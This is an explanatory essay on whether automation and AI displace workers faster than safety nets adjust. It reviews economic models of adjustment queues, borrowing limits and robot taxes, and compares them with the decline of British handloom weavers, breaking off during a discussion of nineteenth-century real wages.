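# Automation that displaces workers faster than safety nets adjust, and what engineers owe to those affected

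## Displacement, adjustment and safety nets: the terms of the question

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. When it eliminates someone's job, or the work that made up the job, economists call the loss displacement. Adjustment is the period that follows, until the person has a new job or has stopped looking for one. It can involve searching, retraining, moving house and sometimes retiring early. Most rich countries support people through this period with a safety net of unemployment payments, training and other aid, some of it public and some agreed between employers and unions.

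Many people who worry about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) say that machines can now eliminate jobs faster than workers can find new ones, and faster than training and public support can grow. Some infer that the engineers who build such machines should give weight to that effect. Both the claim and the inference have serious critics.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression set in. He defined it as unemployment that arises when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", so the term concerned speed from the start. Keynes was optimistic. He called the problem "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that within a century living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight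 times as high. He did not say how long the phase might last, though even ten years, a short time for an economy, is a large part of a working life.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually begin with tasks, because machines seldom take over a whole job at once. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of producing a shirt, which involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. A firm can use a person or a machine for each task.

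Their model puts the tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do the tasks below a point I, and people do the rest. New automation technology raises I, while new kinds of work for people raise N. In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, labour's share of income is N − I. If people do 60 percent of the tasks, they receive 60 percent of the income. If machines take over another tenth of the line, people receive 50 percent, unless new tasks make up the difference.

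Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the arrival of new tasks for workers the reinstatement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect, since cheaper production raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Together, these effects can raise or lower demand for labor. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces causes the full displacement effect but very little productivity effect. But new work has mattered a great deal in the past. By their account, about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

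Insurance claims clerks illustrate the mechanism. O*NET OnLine's *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, an entry in the US government's occupational database, lists more than two dozen tasks for the job. Clerks check forms for completeness, calculate claim amounts, enter data, look up what a policy covers, chase missing information and take calls from customers. Suppose that an insurer's 100 clerks spend 60 percent of their time on forms, calculations and data entry, and that software takes over all of that work.

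If the number of claims stays the same, the remaining work needs 40 clerks, and 60 jobs are lost. A small branch may lose its last clerk's job too. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes employers adding the leftover tasks to someone else's job when they become too few or too intermittent to sustain a separate role.

The insurer may instead keep its clerks and have them spend most of the day with claimants and on difficult cases, which can make the job better paid. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, reports a model by the economists Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann of what would happen if software fully automated the processing and analysis of records. In the model, average wages rise in the occupations that do a lot of this work, because workers have more time for coordination, communication and negotiation.

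Automation can also raise the demand for clerks. Cheaper handling might let the insurer sell policies that once cost too much to administer, such as cover for a phone or a weekend trip, and these new policies would bring more claims. The insurer would need 100 clerks again if claims reached two and a half times their old level, and more if claims grew further.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on a job depends partly on how costly it is to separate the job's tasks. Where an employer can separate them easily, AI narrows the job, and employment falls unless customers buy much more as the price drops. Where the tasks belong together, AI improves the work and the person stays. For example, an insurance clerk who talks to a claimant may notice inconsistencies in the claim form, and an insurer that assigns the conversation and the form to different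 workers loses that check.

### Layoffs and missing hiring

An insurer can go from 100 clerks to 40 without dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty as people retire or resign, which managers call attrition. A growing firm can also end up with fewer workers than it otherwise would have by recruiting less. In both cases, the loss falls on applicants who are never hired. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of the dispute for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes this possibility in the case made by those most alarmed about AI. In that scenario, there might still be human lawyers and consultants, but if AI made their expertise a cheap commodity, firms could hire far fewer juniors each year.

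Hiring that never happens is hard to measure. The standard US count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. It excludes a school leaver who would have become a claims clerk ten years ago but now finds no vacancy. The definition also does not distinguish between underlying causes, so the count combines jobs lost to automation with those lost to bankruptcies, mergers and bad management.

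### How much, and how fast

Arguments about automation often conflate how much work machines will eventually do with adoption speed, which is how quickly they take over that work. In the United States, food production employed 41 percent of the workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. That is an enormous amount of displacement, but over a century much of such a change can happen because children do not take up their parents' work.

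Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the final amount of automation fixed and varies only its speed. Speed matters in his model because adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers whom employers, colleges and support services can bring back into work each year, is limited. Suppose a country will automate 100,000 jobs and can return 8,000 people a year to work. If automation takes twenty years, it displaces 5,000 workers a year and no queue forms. If it takes five years, it displaces 20,000 a year, 60,000 people are still waiting for work at the end, and clearing that queue takes another seven and a half years.

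In Levy Yeyati's account, some workers leave the labour force rather than wait that long, the younger ones through disability insurance and the older ones through retirement. His result depends on training capacity growing slowly, but employers in expanding industries might well train people faster than any public college does. How much capacity can grow is an empirical question, and a good part of the disagreement depends on the answer.

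### Safety nets and how they lag

The safety net is a collection of schemes, most of them built for purposes other than responding to automation. Each has its own conditions and leaves some people out.

| Kind of support | What it provides | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Temporary payments after the loss of a job | People with too short a work record, including those never hired |
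| Cash aid | Payments to households with low incomes | Displaced workers with savings or a partner who earns |
| Disability benefits | Longer-term income for people whose health keeps them from working | Healthy people whose skills no longer sell |
| Retraining | Courses, credentials and advice | People who cannot live without pay while they study |
| Wage insurance | Part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one | People who have not found a new job |
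| Collective agreements | Notice, severance pay, transfers within the firm | Workers whom no agreement covers |

A safety net can fall behind in two ways. The first is a shortage of capacity, when the right scheme exists but too many people need it. Levy Yeyati lists the resources retraining needs, including instructors, course places, counselling and help with moving, all of which take time to put in place after a government funds them. Cash benefits such as unemployment insurance can reach twice as many people much sooner than a college can train twice as many.

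The second is a delay in the rules. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme of benefits, training and wage insurance, was designed for workers displaced by imports. A clerk replaced by software is not eligible, even if the programme has free places. She can become eligible only if legislators notice the problem, agree on a remedy and pass it into law. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* suggests that the present alarm over AI may be overdone, but still warns of a real risk that budgets and interest rates will respond too slowly to short-term disruption. Tawil proposes that governments try out wage insurance and new kinds of training now, before anyone knows which forecast is right.

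### When total employment holds up

Total employment is a net figure, so it does not change if 60 clerks lose their jobs in one town and a software firm in another hires 60 graduates. The clerks may lack the skills for the new jobs, live too far away or be too old to interest the employer, and what they know about their old firm's policies and systems is worth little elsewhere.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, from all causes, from 2023 through 2025. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. Among those who had lost one full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. Comparing workers' new pay with their old pay can understate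 their losses, so economists compare it with the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs, which has usually risen in the meantime.

Averages within an occupation can also hide losses. In the model that McKay describes, the occupation's average wage rises while some of its former workers end up worse off. Workers who are best at processing records, and less good with people, tend to switch jobs and see their wages fall. The biggest gains go to newcomers who are good with customers and whom the record-keeping used to keep out.

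### The lump of labour fallacy

Economists usually answer fears of automation by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, which the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) defines as the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. On that assumption, every task a machine takes is permanently lost to people. But *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, explains that savings from automation turn into higher wages, higher profits or lower prices. People then spend that money, which creates jobs, mostly in existing occupations such as personal training.

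This is a strong answer to the belief that work is about to run out, and the history of farming supports it. It is a weaker answer to the claim that displacement is outrunning adjustment, because someone who makes that claim can accept that new jobs will come and say only that they will come later, elsewhere, or to other people. The American labour economist Robert Hoxie made this point in 1917, in a passage reproduced in Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017). He granted that the economists were right about society as a whole and in the long run, but answered that for the workers concerned "there is no society as a whole". Tom Walker, in a 2007 article whose abstract appears on EconoSpeak (2014), goes further and questions whether the lump-of-labour fallacy is authentic, since explanations of it contradict one another.

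The economist Daniel Susskind raises a more radical objection. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) writes that machines substitute for people at some tasks and complement them at others, and that the balance decides whether demand for human work rises or falls. He accepts that technology increases the total amount of work. But he argues, as the magazine HRM reports, that it is a mistake to assume people must do the extra work. Satellite navigation, for example, helps human drivers now but will also make driverless cars more efficient. If he is right, adjustment could fail even if automation advances slowly, which is a separate concern from automation outpacing safety nets.

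### From the inventor to the government

Studies of "AI exposure" estimate which tasks a system could do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that exposure alone does not show that a firm will adopt the system, give it a particular task or lay off a worker. Several people have to make decisions before any of these things happens.

In the case of the claims clerk, researchers invent a model that can extract information from documents. Engineers at a software company turn it into a product and choose whether it prepares a file for a clerk to approve or settles the claim without one. The insurer's managers decide whether to buy it, how quickly to introduce it, and whether to shrink the department through dismissals or attrition. They also decide how much warning to give; about 45 percent of the long-tenured workers in the Bureau's survey had written notice. Governments set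 the terms of unemployment insurance, pay for training and can require a human decision in certain cases. They can also encourage adoption, and US policy, as Tawil notes, has been to speed up the spread of AI.

No one in this chain bears the whole cost of what it produces. Levy Yeyati points out that each additional person in the queue for retraining slows it down for everyone already there, and the employer who made the cut does not pay for the delay. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision.

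### Three questions

The claim that automation displaces workers faster than safety nets adjust, and the inference that engineers therefore owe something to those affected, raise three questions. The first is how fast displacement is happening, counting workers who are never hired as well as those laid off. According to Tawil, much of the current dispute is about this question. Some expect AI to take over a large part of office work within about a decade, while others think that unreliable systems and slow-moving firms will spread the change over several decades.

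Another question is whether adjustment keeps up with displacement. That depends on how quickly new jobs appear, who can get them, how many people training and support programs can serve, and how long governments take to change the rules.

The last question is what engineers owe the people affected, and answers to the first two do not settle it. Someone could give the gloomiest answer to both and still think the remedy belongs to governments, which can tax the gains and compensate the losers. Others may expect most displaced workers to manage, but still think that an engineer who could spare some of them a few bad years with little sacrifice ought to do so.

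## Economic models of automation that comes too fast

Several economists have built models in which automation does more harm when it comes quickly, even if it eventually takes over the same amount of work. Each model is a set of equations for how firms, workers and sometimes a government behave, with numbers chosen to match recorded wages, job changes and savings. Economists can use these models to work out what would follow if AI displaced workers quickly, and which assumptions that conclusion needs, but not to predict how fast AI will displace them. Some of the models support a temporary tax on automation, popularly known as a robot tax, while in others the tax achieves little or nothing.

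### The same automation at two speeds

Levy Yeyati represents the spread of automation with an S-shaped curve. If a is the share of the eventual automation that firms have already carried out, it grows according to

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

where κ sets the speed. The product a(1 − a) is close to zero when hardly any firm has automated, and again when nearly all have. It peaks at one quarter, when automation is half complete. If machines will eventually do a share ī of all work, firms therefore displace at most īκ/4 of the workforce in a year.

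He sets ī at 0.35 and starts counting when a tenth of the change has already happened. With κ = 0.30, displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. With κ = 1, the peak is 8.75 percent and adoption takes 4.4 years. In a country with ten million workers, firms would displace 3.15 million people in total at either speed, but the worst year would account for about 260,000 of them at the slower speed and 875,000 at the faster one.

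These people join a queue for retraining and other help, as in the simpler example of 100,000 jobs above. Here, though, the queue slows people down well before the system is full. If U people are waiting and the country can return at most Z people a year to work, the number who succeed each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

The figure 1.26 comes from US training records and means that a person with no one else in the system would need about nine and a half months to retrain and find work. The average wait is about 17 months if the queue grows to one year's worth of capacity, and just over three years if it grows to three years' worth.

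In the model, some displaced workers leave the labour force. They occasionally get the chance, and they take it if leaving is worth more to them than waiting. Waiting is less attractive when the queue is long, or when workers expect to enter a new industry alongside many other retrained workers, because the influx lowers pay there.

To find out how many people leave in ordinary times, Levy Yeyati used a US survey from January 2024. Among displaced workers who were no longer searching, about 8 percent had left the labour force, ranging from 4 percent of those under 35 to 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67. This count is narrower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 15.7 percent because it includes only leavers who had drawn unemployment insurance or had worked again since losing their job. He then adjusted the model so that 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave for good at the slower speed.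 At the faster speed, 26.0 percent do, which in the country of ten million workers is about 820,000 people instead of 250,000.

### What faster adoption would have to deliver

Faster adoption also gives everyone the higher productivity sooner. Both paths lead to the same final level, so the benefit is a few extra years of higher output. Levy Yeyati calculates that for those years to make up for the harm, the final productivity gain must reach 7.2 percent if the aim is welfare and 12.0 percent if it is output. The welfare figure is lower because he counts the free time of people who stop working as worth 58 percent of the earnings they give up, a value from an experiment with job applicants.

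He compares these thresholds with productivity gains of 4.1 to 9.4 percent, which he derives from OECD forecasts. A gain of 9.4 percent would be enough to justify the faster transition in terms of welfare, but not output. A gain of 4.1 percent would not be enough to justify it on either measure.

The thresholds depend on how many people the country can return to work each year:

| Capacity per year, as a share of the workforce | Productivity gain needed (welfare) | Productivity gain needed (output) |
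|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

A country with twice the reference capacity could justify the faster path with a much smaller gain. The required gain also falls at the lowest capacities, but there it falls because so many people leave the labour force even at the slower speed that going faster does less additional damage.

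Levy Yeyati assumed these capacities and did not measure them. His reference value of 2.6 percent is the peak displacement on the slower path. One federal scheme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, a tiny share of the US workforce, but that figure doesn't show total capacity because most people have other ways back to work. He also assumed the shape of the queue equation and the share of work that machines finally take over. The welfare threshold depends heavily on that share, rising from 3.8 percent if machines take over 25 percent of all work to 9.9 percent if they take over 45 percent. If capacity grows by 5 percent a year, the threshold falls only slightly, to 6.5 percent.

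The sizes of these effects are therefore illustrations. The direction is more secure, unless capacity can grow about as quickly as firms automate.

### What one displacement costs other people

Levy Yeyati also calculates the loss from the delay that each displaced worker causes for others in the queue. When a firm displaces one more worker at the peak of the slower path, the total loss is worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and the remaining 1.29 years fall on others in the queue.

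If the firm waits five years, the cost to others falls from 1.29 to 0.46 years of earnings. Discounting later costs would by itself lower the figure only to about 1.06. The rest of the drop is due mainly to a shorter queue. With twice the capacity, the cost to others at the peak would be 0.31 years.

Suppose that automating a job now, instead of in five years, is worth one year of average earnings to a firm. Waiting would save workers a total of 1.29 years of earnings, so automating early does more harm than good. But the firm has no reason to wait, because it does not pay for the harm. Severance pay would only partly fix this, because even a firm that fully compensated its own worker would ignore the 0.83 years of earnings that automating early costs other workers.

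### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even without a queue. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) studies displaced workers whose pay falls before partly recovering, and who cannot borrow to get by in the meantime.

A hypothetical clerk earns $50,000 a year until software takes over much of her occupation. She then lives on $25,000 a year while she searches for work and retrains, and five years later she earns $45,000. She would like to borrow during the bad years and repay in the good ones, but lenders are wary of people without steady work. An extra dollar in the bad years is therefore worth 1.8 times as much to her as an extra dollar later, if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends, as Beraja and Zorzi assume in their main calculations.

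A firm deciding how much to automate uses the market interest rate to compare present and future money. At 2 percent, a dollar today is worth only about 10 percent more than a dollar in five years. If everyone could borrow, this rate would reflect how everyone weighs the present against the future, and the firm's decision would be efficient. But when displaced workers cannot borrow, the rate reflects only the preferences of people who can. The firm then gives too little weight to the early years, when automation hurts displaced workers most.

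In a simple version of the model, Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government could make displaced workers better off without making other workers worse off. It would tax automation, which raises displaced workers' pay early on. It would also discourage some of them from moving into other occupations, which protects the pay of workers already there. Displaced workers would give up some later income but gain early income that they value more.

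This argument does not depend on a preference for equality. Beraja and Zorzi weight each group of workers to cancel out the benefit of moving money from richer people to poorer ones, and a tax on automation still raises total welfare. Earlier arguments for robot taxes mostly assumed a government willing to give up some output for a fairer distribution.

They then fit a more detailed model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years under the best policy. The tax starts at about 5 percent of firms' spending on automation, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent, because the government in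 this model has no way to compensate them. The overall gain is 0.20 percent.

That is a modest benefit for an economy-wide tax, and AI could make it larger or smaller. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains in experiments where pay in automated occupations diverged from pay in other occupations faster than it did historically. But they also point out that AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than a cashier or a driver. If most people displaced by AI have savings, this reason for slowing it down is weaker.

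A government that could find the displaced workers and support them generously would not need to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that wage supplements would have to give each affected worker about $19,000 to help as much as the tax on automation does. The total cost would be roughly $1.1 trillion, before any contribution from other workers. Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022, and even a permanent commitment to that annual amount would be worth only about $28 billion.

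A government can also slow automation without a new tax, by temporarily reducing existing subsidies for it. South Korea has cut its tax credit for investment in automation. Nevada, by contrast, imposed an excise tax on transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and officials in Geneva proposed a tax on shops that install automated cashiers.

### Taxing machines and slowing invention

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, arrive at a similar tax, but their government does care how the gains are shared. In their model, a worker who competes with a machine can earn no more than the machine costs. As the machine gets cheaper, her pay falls until she finds a different kind of job. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises both its price and her pay by 10 percent.

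The best policy depends heavily on how long people stay in such jobs. Lehr and Restrepo infer this from the earnings of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, and conclude that only 2.7 percent of them a year moved to unaffected work. At that rate, about half would still be there after 25 years. In their model, the best response would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on automation from 1985 to 1995, which the government would then phase out. The starting rate ranges from 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks.

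Without the tax, automation of routine jobs leaves workers in those jobs 1 to 3 percent worse off and everyone else 8 percent better off. The tax makes the affected workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off than they would be without it, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. If workers can save, the best policy in the model keeps the machines out entirely for about the first five years. That amounts to announcing the technology in advance, so people can save and start looking for other work.

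A tax on automation that supports pay in a declining occupation can encourage workers to stay in it. Lehr and Restrepo account for this effect and find that the government should still start with a tax, but withdraw it sooner. In some cases, it should subsidise automation by 2020 to reward workers who left the occupation.

If machines had improved half as fast, welfare in their model would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax in place.

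The reason is that a tax raises revenue, unlike slower invention. Suppose a machine does a task for $50. A 10 percent tax raises the price to $55, so a competing worker can also charge $55. The government collects the extra $5 and can return it to households. Now suppose there is no tax, but the machine costs $55 because engineers have not yet improved it. The worker gains just as much, but the extra $5 is spent on more materials, electricity and labour, leaving nothing to return to households. The tax causes some waste because a few firms will keep using more expensive methods, but a small tax deters only purchases that were barely worth making, so the waste is small.

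Lehr and Restrepo also show that once the best tax is in place, faster invention is always good, because a government that wants slower automation can get the same effect by taxing the machines, and keep the revenue. So someone who worries about displacement can favour rapid research and still want firms to adopt the results gradually. There may even be too little research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, has an optional setting in which investors put too little into AI research because much of the benefit goes to others. If so, a government could subsidise the research and tax the use of automation at the same time. Lehr and Restrepo describe their tax as an addition to any such subsidy.

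Levy Yeyati's slower path also brings in no tax revenue, yet it often produces better results than the faster one because displaced workers in that model queue for help and slow one another down. In Lehr and Restrepo's main calculations, workers leave declining jobs at the same rate however many others are leaving. If help for displaced workers really is congested, Lehr and Restrepo's finding that slower progress brings no gain may not hold for a sudden wave of automation.

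### Firms that lay off one another's customers

Displaced workers are also customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show how firms could therefore automate so much that their own profits suffer.

In a hypothetical industry of seven firms, a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30, so a firm that automates the task saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70 poorer. If workers spend half their income on this industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. But the firm that laid her off bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5, and its rivals bear the other $30.

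Fitting AI into a firm's work gets harder as the firm automates more tasks. Suppose fitting it to the next task costs $1 when the firm has automated 1 percent of its tasks, $2 at 2 percent, and so on. A firm acting alone will continue until this cost reaches $65, its $70 saving minus its $5 share of lost sales, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. If all seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 in lost sales from the $70 saving and stop at 35 percent.

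On these figures, automation raises profits by about 6 percent of the original wage bill at the 35 percent level, but by less than 2 percent at the 65 percent level. Workers are also worse off at the higher level. Yet no single firm can do better by holding back, because it would still lose sales through its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings. Promises of restraint would not last, for the same reason. A monopolist would automate the right amount because it would bear the whole loss in sales itself, and the problem gets worse as the number of firms grows.

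Everything depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this share η, and the sales that the industry loses for each automated task are λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage and λ the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. With the other numbers as above, their formulas give the following results:

| Income that displaced workers recover | Tasks that firms automate on their own | Tasks they would automate together |
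|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 20% |
| 30% | 65% | 35% |
| 70% | 68% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

The amount of automation that would serve the firms best changes from row to row, but the amount they choose hardly does. If displaced workers recover all their income, competition does no harm, and if they move on to better-paid work, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the upper rows are more realistic, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

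The model does not include time, because each firm decides only once. Speed matters through η, which will be low if people lose their jobs faster than they find new ones. Retraining and wage insurance raise η and so reduce the excess. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would support living standards but would not change any firm's decision. An ordinary tax on profits would not change it either. The remedy that removes the excess completely is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose. In the example, this tax is $30, the same as the cost of the AI.

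A weak point of the argument is that the basic model covers one industry and assumes that its owners spend none of their profits on its products. It therefore leaves out the effect that the think tank ITIF cited in its reply to the lump of labour fallacy, that savings from automation come back as spending. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some profits return to the industry, the excess automation shrinks but normally survives. But if owners spend their profits in other industries, those industries gain the sales that this one loses, and the economy as a whole may not have automated too much.

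They also acknowledge that they measure welfare in money. This misses the gain when more productive AI lowers prices and people can buy more with the same income. The model gives a clear account of how firms could damage their own market, but its numbers are illustrative and do not establish that firms are doing so now.

### Models in which a robot tax does little good

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) compares four taxes in a model of the US economy and finds that the best rate for a robot tax is zero. Machines in the model replace unskilled workers. Taxing the machines would fund payments to those workers, but owners would invest less, and over time the lost production would roughly cancel the benefit. A tax on consumption does better because it raises money without changing a firm's choice between machines and people.

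This seems to contradict the models above mostly because it answers a different question. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* compares the economy before a technical advance with the economy long after it, when everyone has finished adjusting. Beraja and Zorzi also find no reason for a tax that far ahead, and neither do Lehr and Restrepo. Their taxes are for the years in between, which the comparison leaves out.

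Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) prove in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that, under certain conditions, a robot tax is unnecessary even though automation displaces people. If a government sets its taxes on labour and capital at the best levels, prices reflect what workers and machines cost society, and firms choose correctly between them.

They then argue that the United States does not meet this condition. They estimate that it taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent in the 2010s, and software and equipment at only about 10 percent. A firm may therefore buy a machine that uses more resources than the worker it replaces, because labour is taxed more heavily. The best solution would be to tax labour at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent, which would raise employment by 4 percent. If Congress will not do that, an additional tax of 10.15 percent on automation would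 raise employment by 1.14 percent, mainly by preventing automation that displaces workers but saves firms very little. This argument does not depend on how fast automation happens, so it would support keeping the tax for as long as the bias in the tax system lasts.

Two other well-known studies support taxing robots to reduce inequality. As Beraja and Zorzi describe them, Costinot and Werning assume that workers change occupations instantly, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume that people can borrow freely. Under either assumption, automation is efficient without intervention, so a government has reason to tax it only if it wants a more equal distribution. Costinot and Werning's tax is permanent because it is meant to reduce lasting inequality between people with different abilities. In the model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, existing workers stay in their occupations while new generations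 choose other ones, so the tax falls to zero once the affected workers have retired.

### The assumptions that decide the matter

| Model | Source of the harm | Best tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati | Displaced workers compete for limited help | Not calculated |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | About 5%, rising to 7%, then near zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers remain in jobs with falling pay | 7.5–10% for a decade, then falling |
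| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Layoffs reduce rival firms' sales | Equal to the rivals' lost sales |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | The tax system favours machines over workers | 10.15%, if other taxes stay as they are |
| *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* | Machines lower the pay of unskilled workers | Zero in the long run |

Much of the disagreement over robot taxes is about what else a government can do. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, as in Beraja and Zorzi's, the case for a tax disappears if officials can identify the people automation has hurt and pay them directly. Lehr and Restrepo doubt that officials can do this, citing an estimate that payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance rose by less than one cent for every dollar American workers lost to import competition. General benefits reach more people, but they also go to many whom automation has not affected. When Lehr and Restrepo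 include the protection that US taxes and benefits already give, the best policy still includes a robot tax, but a smaller one that ends sooner.

A robot tax is also hard to target, because officials must decide what counts as a robot. Beraja and Zorzi concede that this is harder for AI software than for a driverless lorry or an automated checkout. The same program may replace one clerk and help another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hope that payroll and procurement records would let a tax office make a rough estimate, but a tax that also fell on uses of AI that help workers would lose part of its benefit.

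The other big disagreement is about how quickly workers can move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo use Colombia, which removed most of its trade barriers between 1990 and 1992, to show why this matters. They estimate that about 3 percent of the affected workers could move each year, and conclude that the government should have kept a quarter of the original tariffs even after ten years. The rapid reform would have been right only if about 20 percent had moved each year.

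The models use very different figures for how long workers take to adjust to automation, but the figures describe different groups. In Levy Yeyati's model, workers who have lost a job and are looking for another need less than ten months to return to work if there is no queue for retraining. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, most workers in a declining occupation take decades to leave it. Many of them never lose their jobs but stay on at falling pay, so they would not be counted in a retraining queue.

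## Historical cases: handloom weavers, telephone operators and dockworkers

For much of the nineteenth century, British handloom weavers stayed in a declining occupation while their pay fell, which is the situation Lehr and Restrepo model. American telephone operators lost their work town by town between the world wars. Dockworkers on the US West Coast accepted machines in 1960 in return for money and guarantees. The three groups differ in how quickly their work disappeared, how the next generation fared and who paid for the change.

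### Handloom weavers

Handloom weavers usually worked at home on yarn from a manufacturer, who paid them by the piece. When factories began to spin cotton in the late eighteenth century, yarn became cheap and manufacturers needed many more people to weave it. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the British cotton trade had 37,000 weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. From 1793 to 1817, weavers earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's.

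Those earnings helped bring about the power loom, a factory loom driven by a steam engine. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented one in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the idea without making it profitable. The first commercially successful design, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. It could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women at lower pay. A new machine for preparing the yarn also allowed each woman, with an assistant, to run two looms.

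Allen calculates that a power loom needed only 33 passes of the shuttle a minute to undercut handloom weavers at their boom-time pay. At their pre-boom pay, it would have needed about 70, a speed that looms reached only around 1820. Cheap labour also delayed the power loom in Ulster. The same looms could weave linen with minor changes, but manufacturers there still used handlooms in the 1840s and began to switch in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages.

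In the British cotton trade, pay collapsed in the 1820s, and most of the jobs disappeared later:

| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188,000 | 108,894 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Between 1820 and 1832, the share of cloth woven on power looms rose from a tenth to more than half, yet the number of handloom weavers fell by only about 5 percent, so employment figures alone gave little sign of trouble. In the ten years after 1835, 128,000 of the remaining 188,000 handloom jobs disappeared. The weavers who stayed earned barely enough to live on, and by mid-century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much.

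People who came of age later had other choices, though not always equivalent ones. If each weaver ran two looms, the 225,000 power looms of 1845 would have employed about 112,000 weavers and their assistants, mostly women, while the handloom trade had lost 180,000 jobs since its peak. Young men could go into building, where real wages were rising, and some could enter the growing number of middle-class occupations. But many people had already made the worse choice of entering the handloom trade, which gained 32,000 weavers between 1812 and 1820, when the power loom was already in commercial use.

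The main public support was poor relief, which parishes paid for out of local taxes and which Parliament made harsher in 1834. Parliament had been more generous to Cartwright, awarding him £10,000 in 1809 after he complained that others were infringing his patents.

The Luddites began smashing knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and within a year others were attacking cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire and power-loom mills in Lancashire. The government sent troops, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Power looms wove only about 1 percent of Britain's cotton cloth in 1812, so they can hardly have caused the weavers' hardship that year. War and expensive food were more to blame. But the Luddites' fear of what the looms would later do to handloom weavers proved correct.

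### How long ordinary wages stagnated

Economic historians largely agree about the weavers' losses but disagree about how British workers as a whole fared. Allen holds that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century and began to rise only around the 1840s. He calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in 1845.

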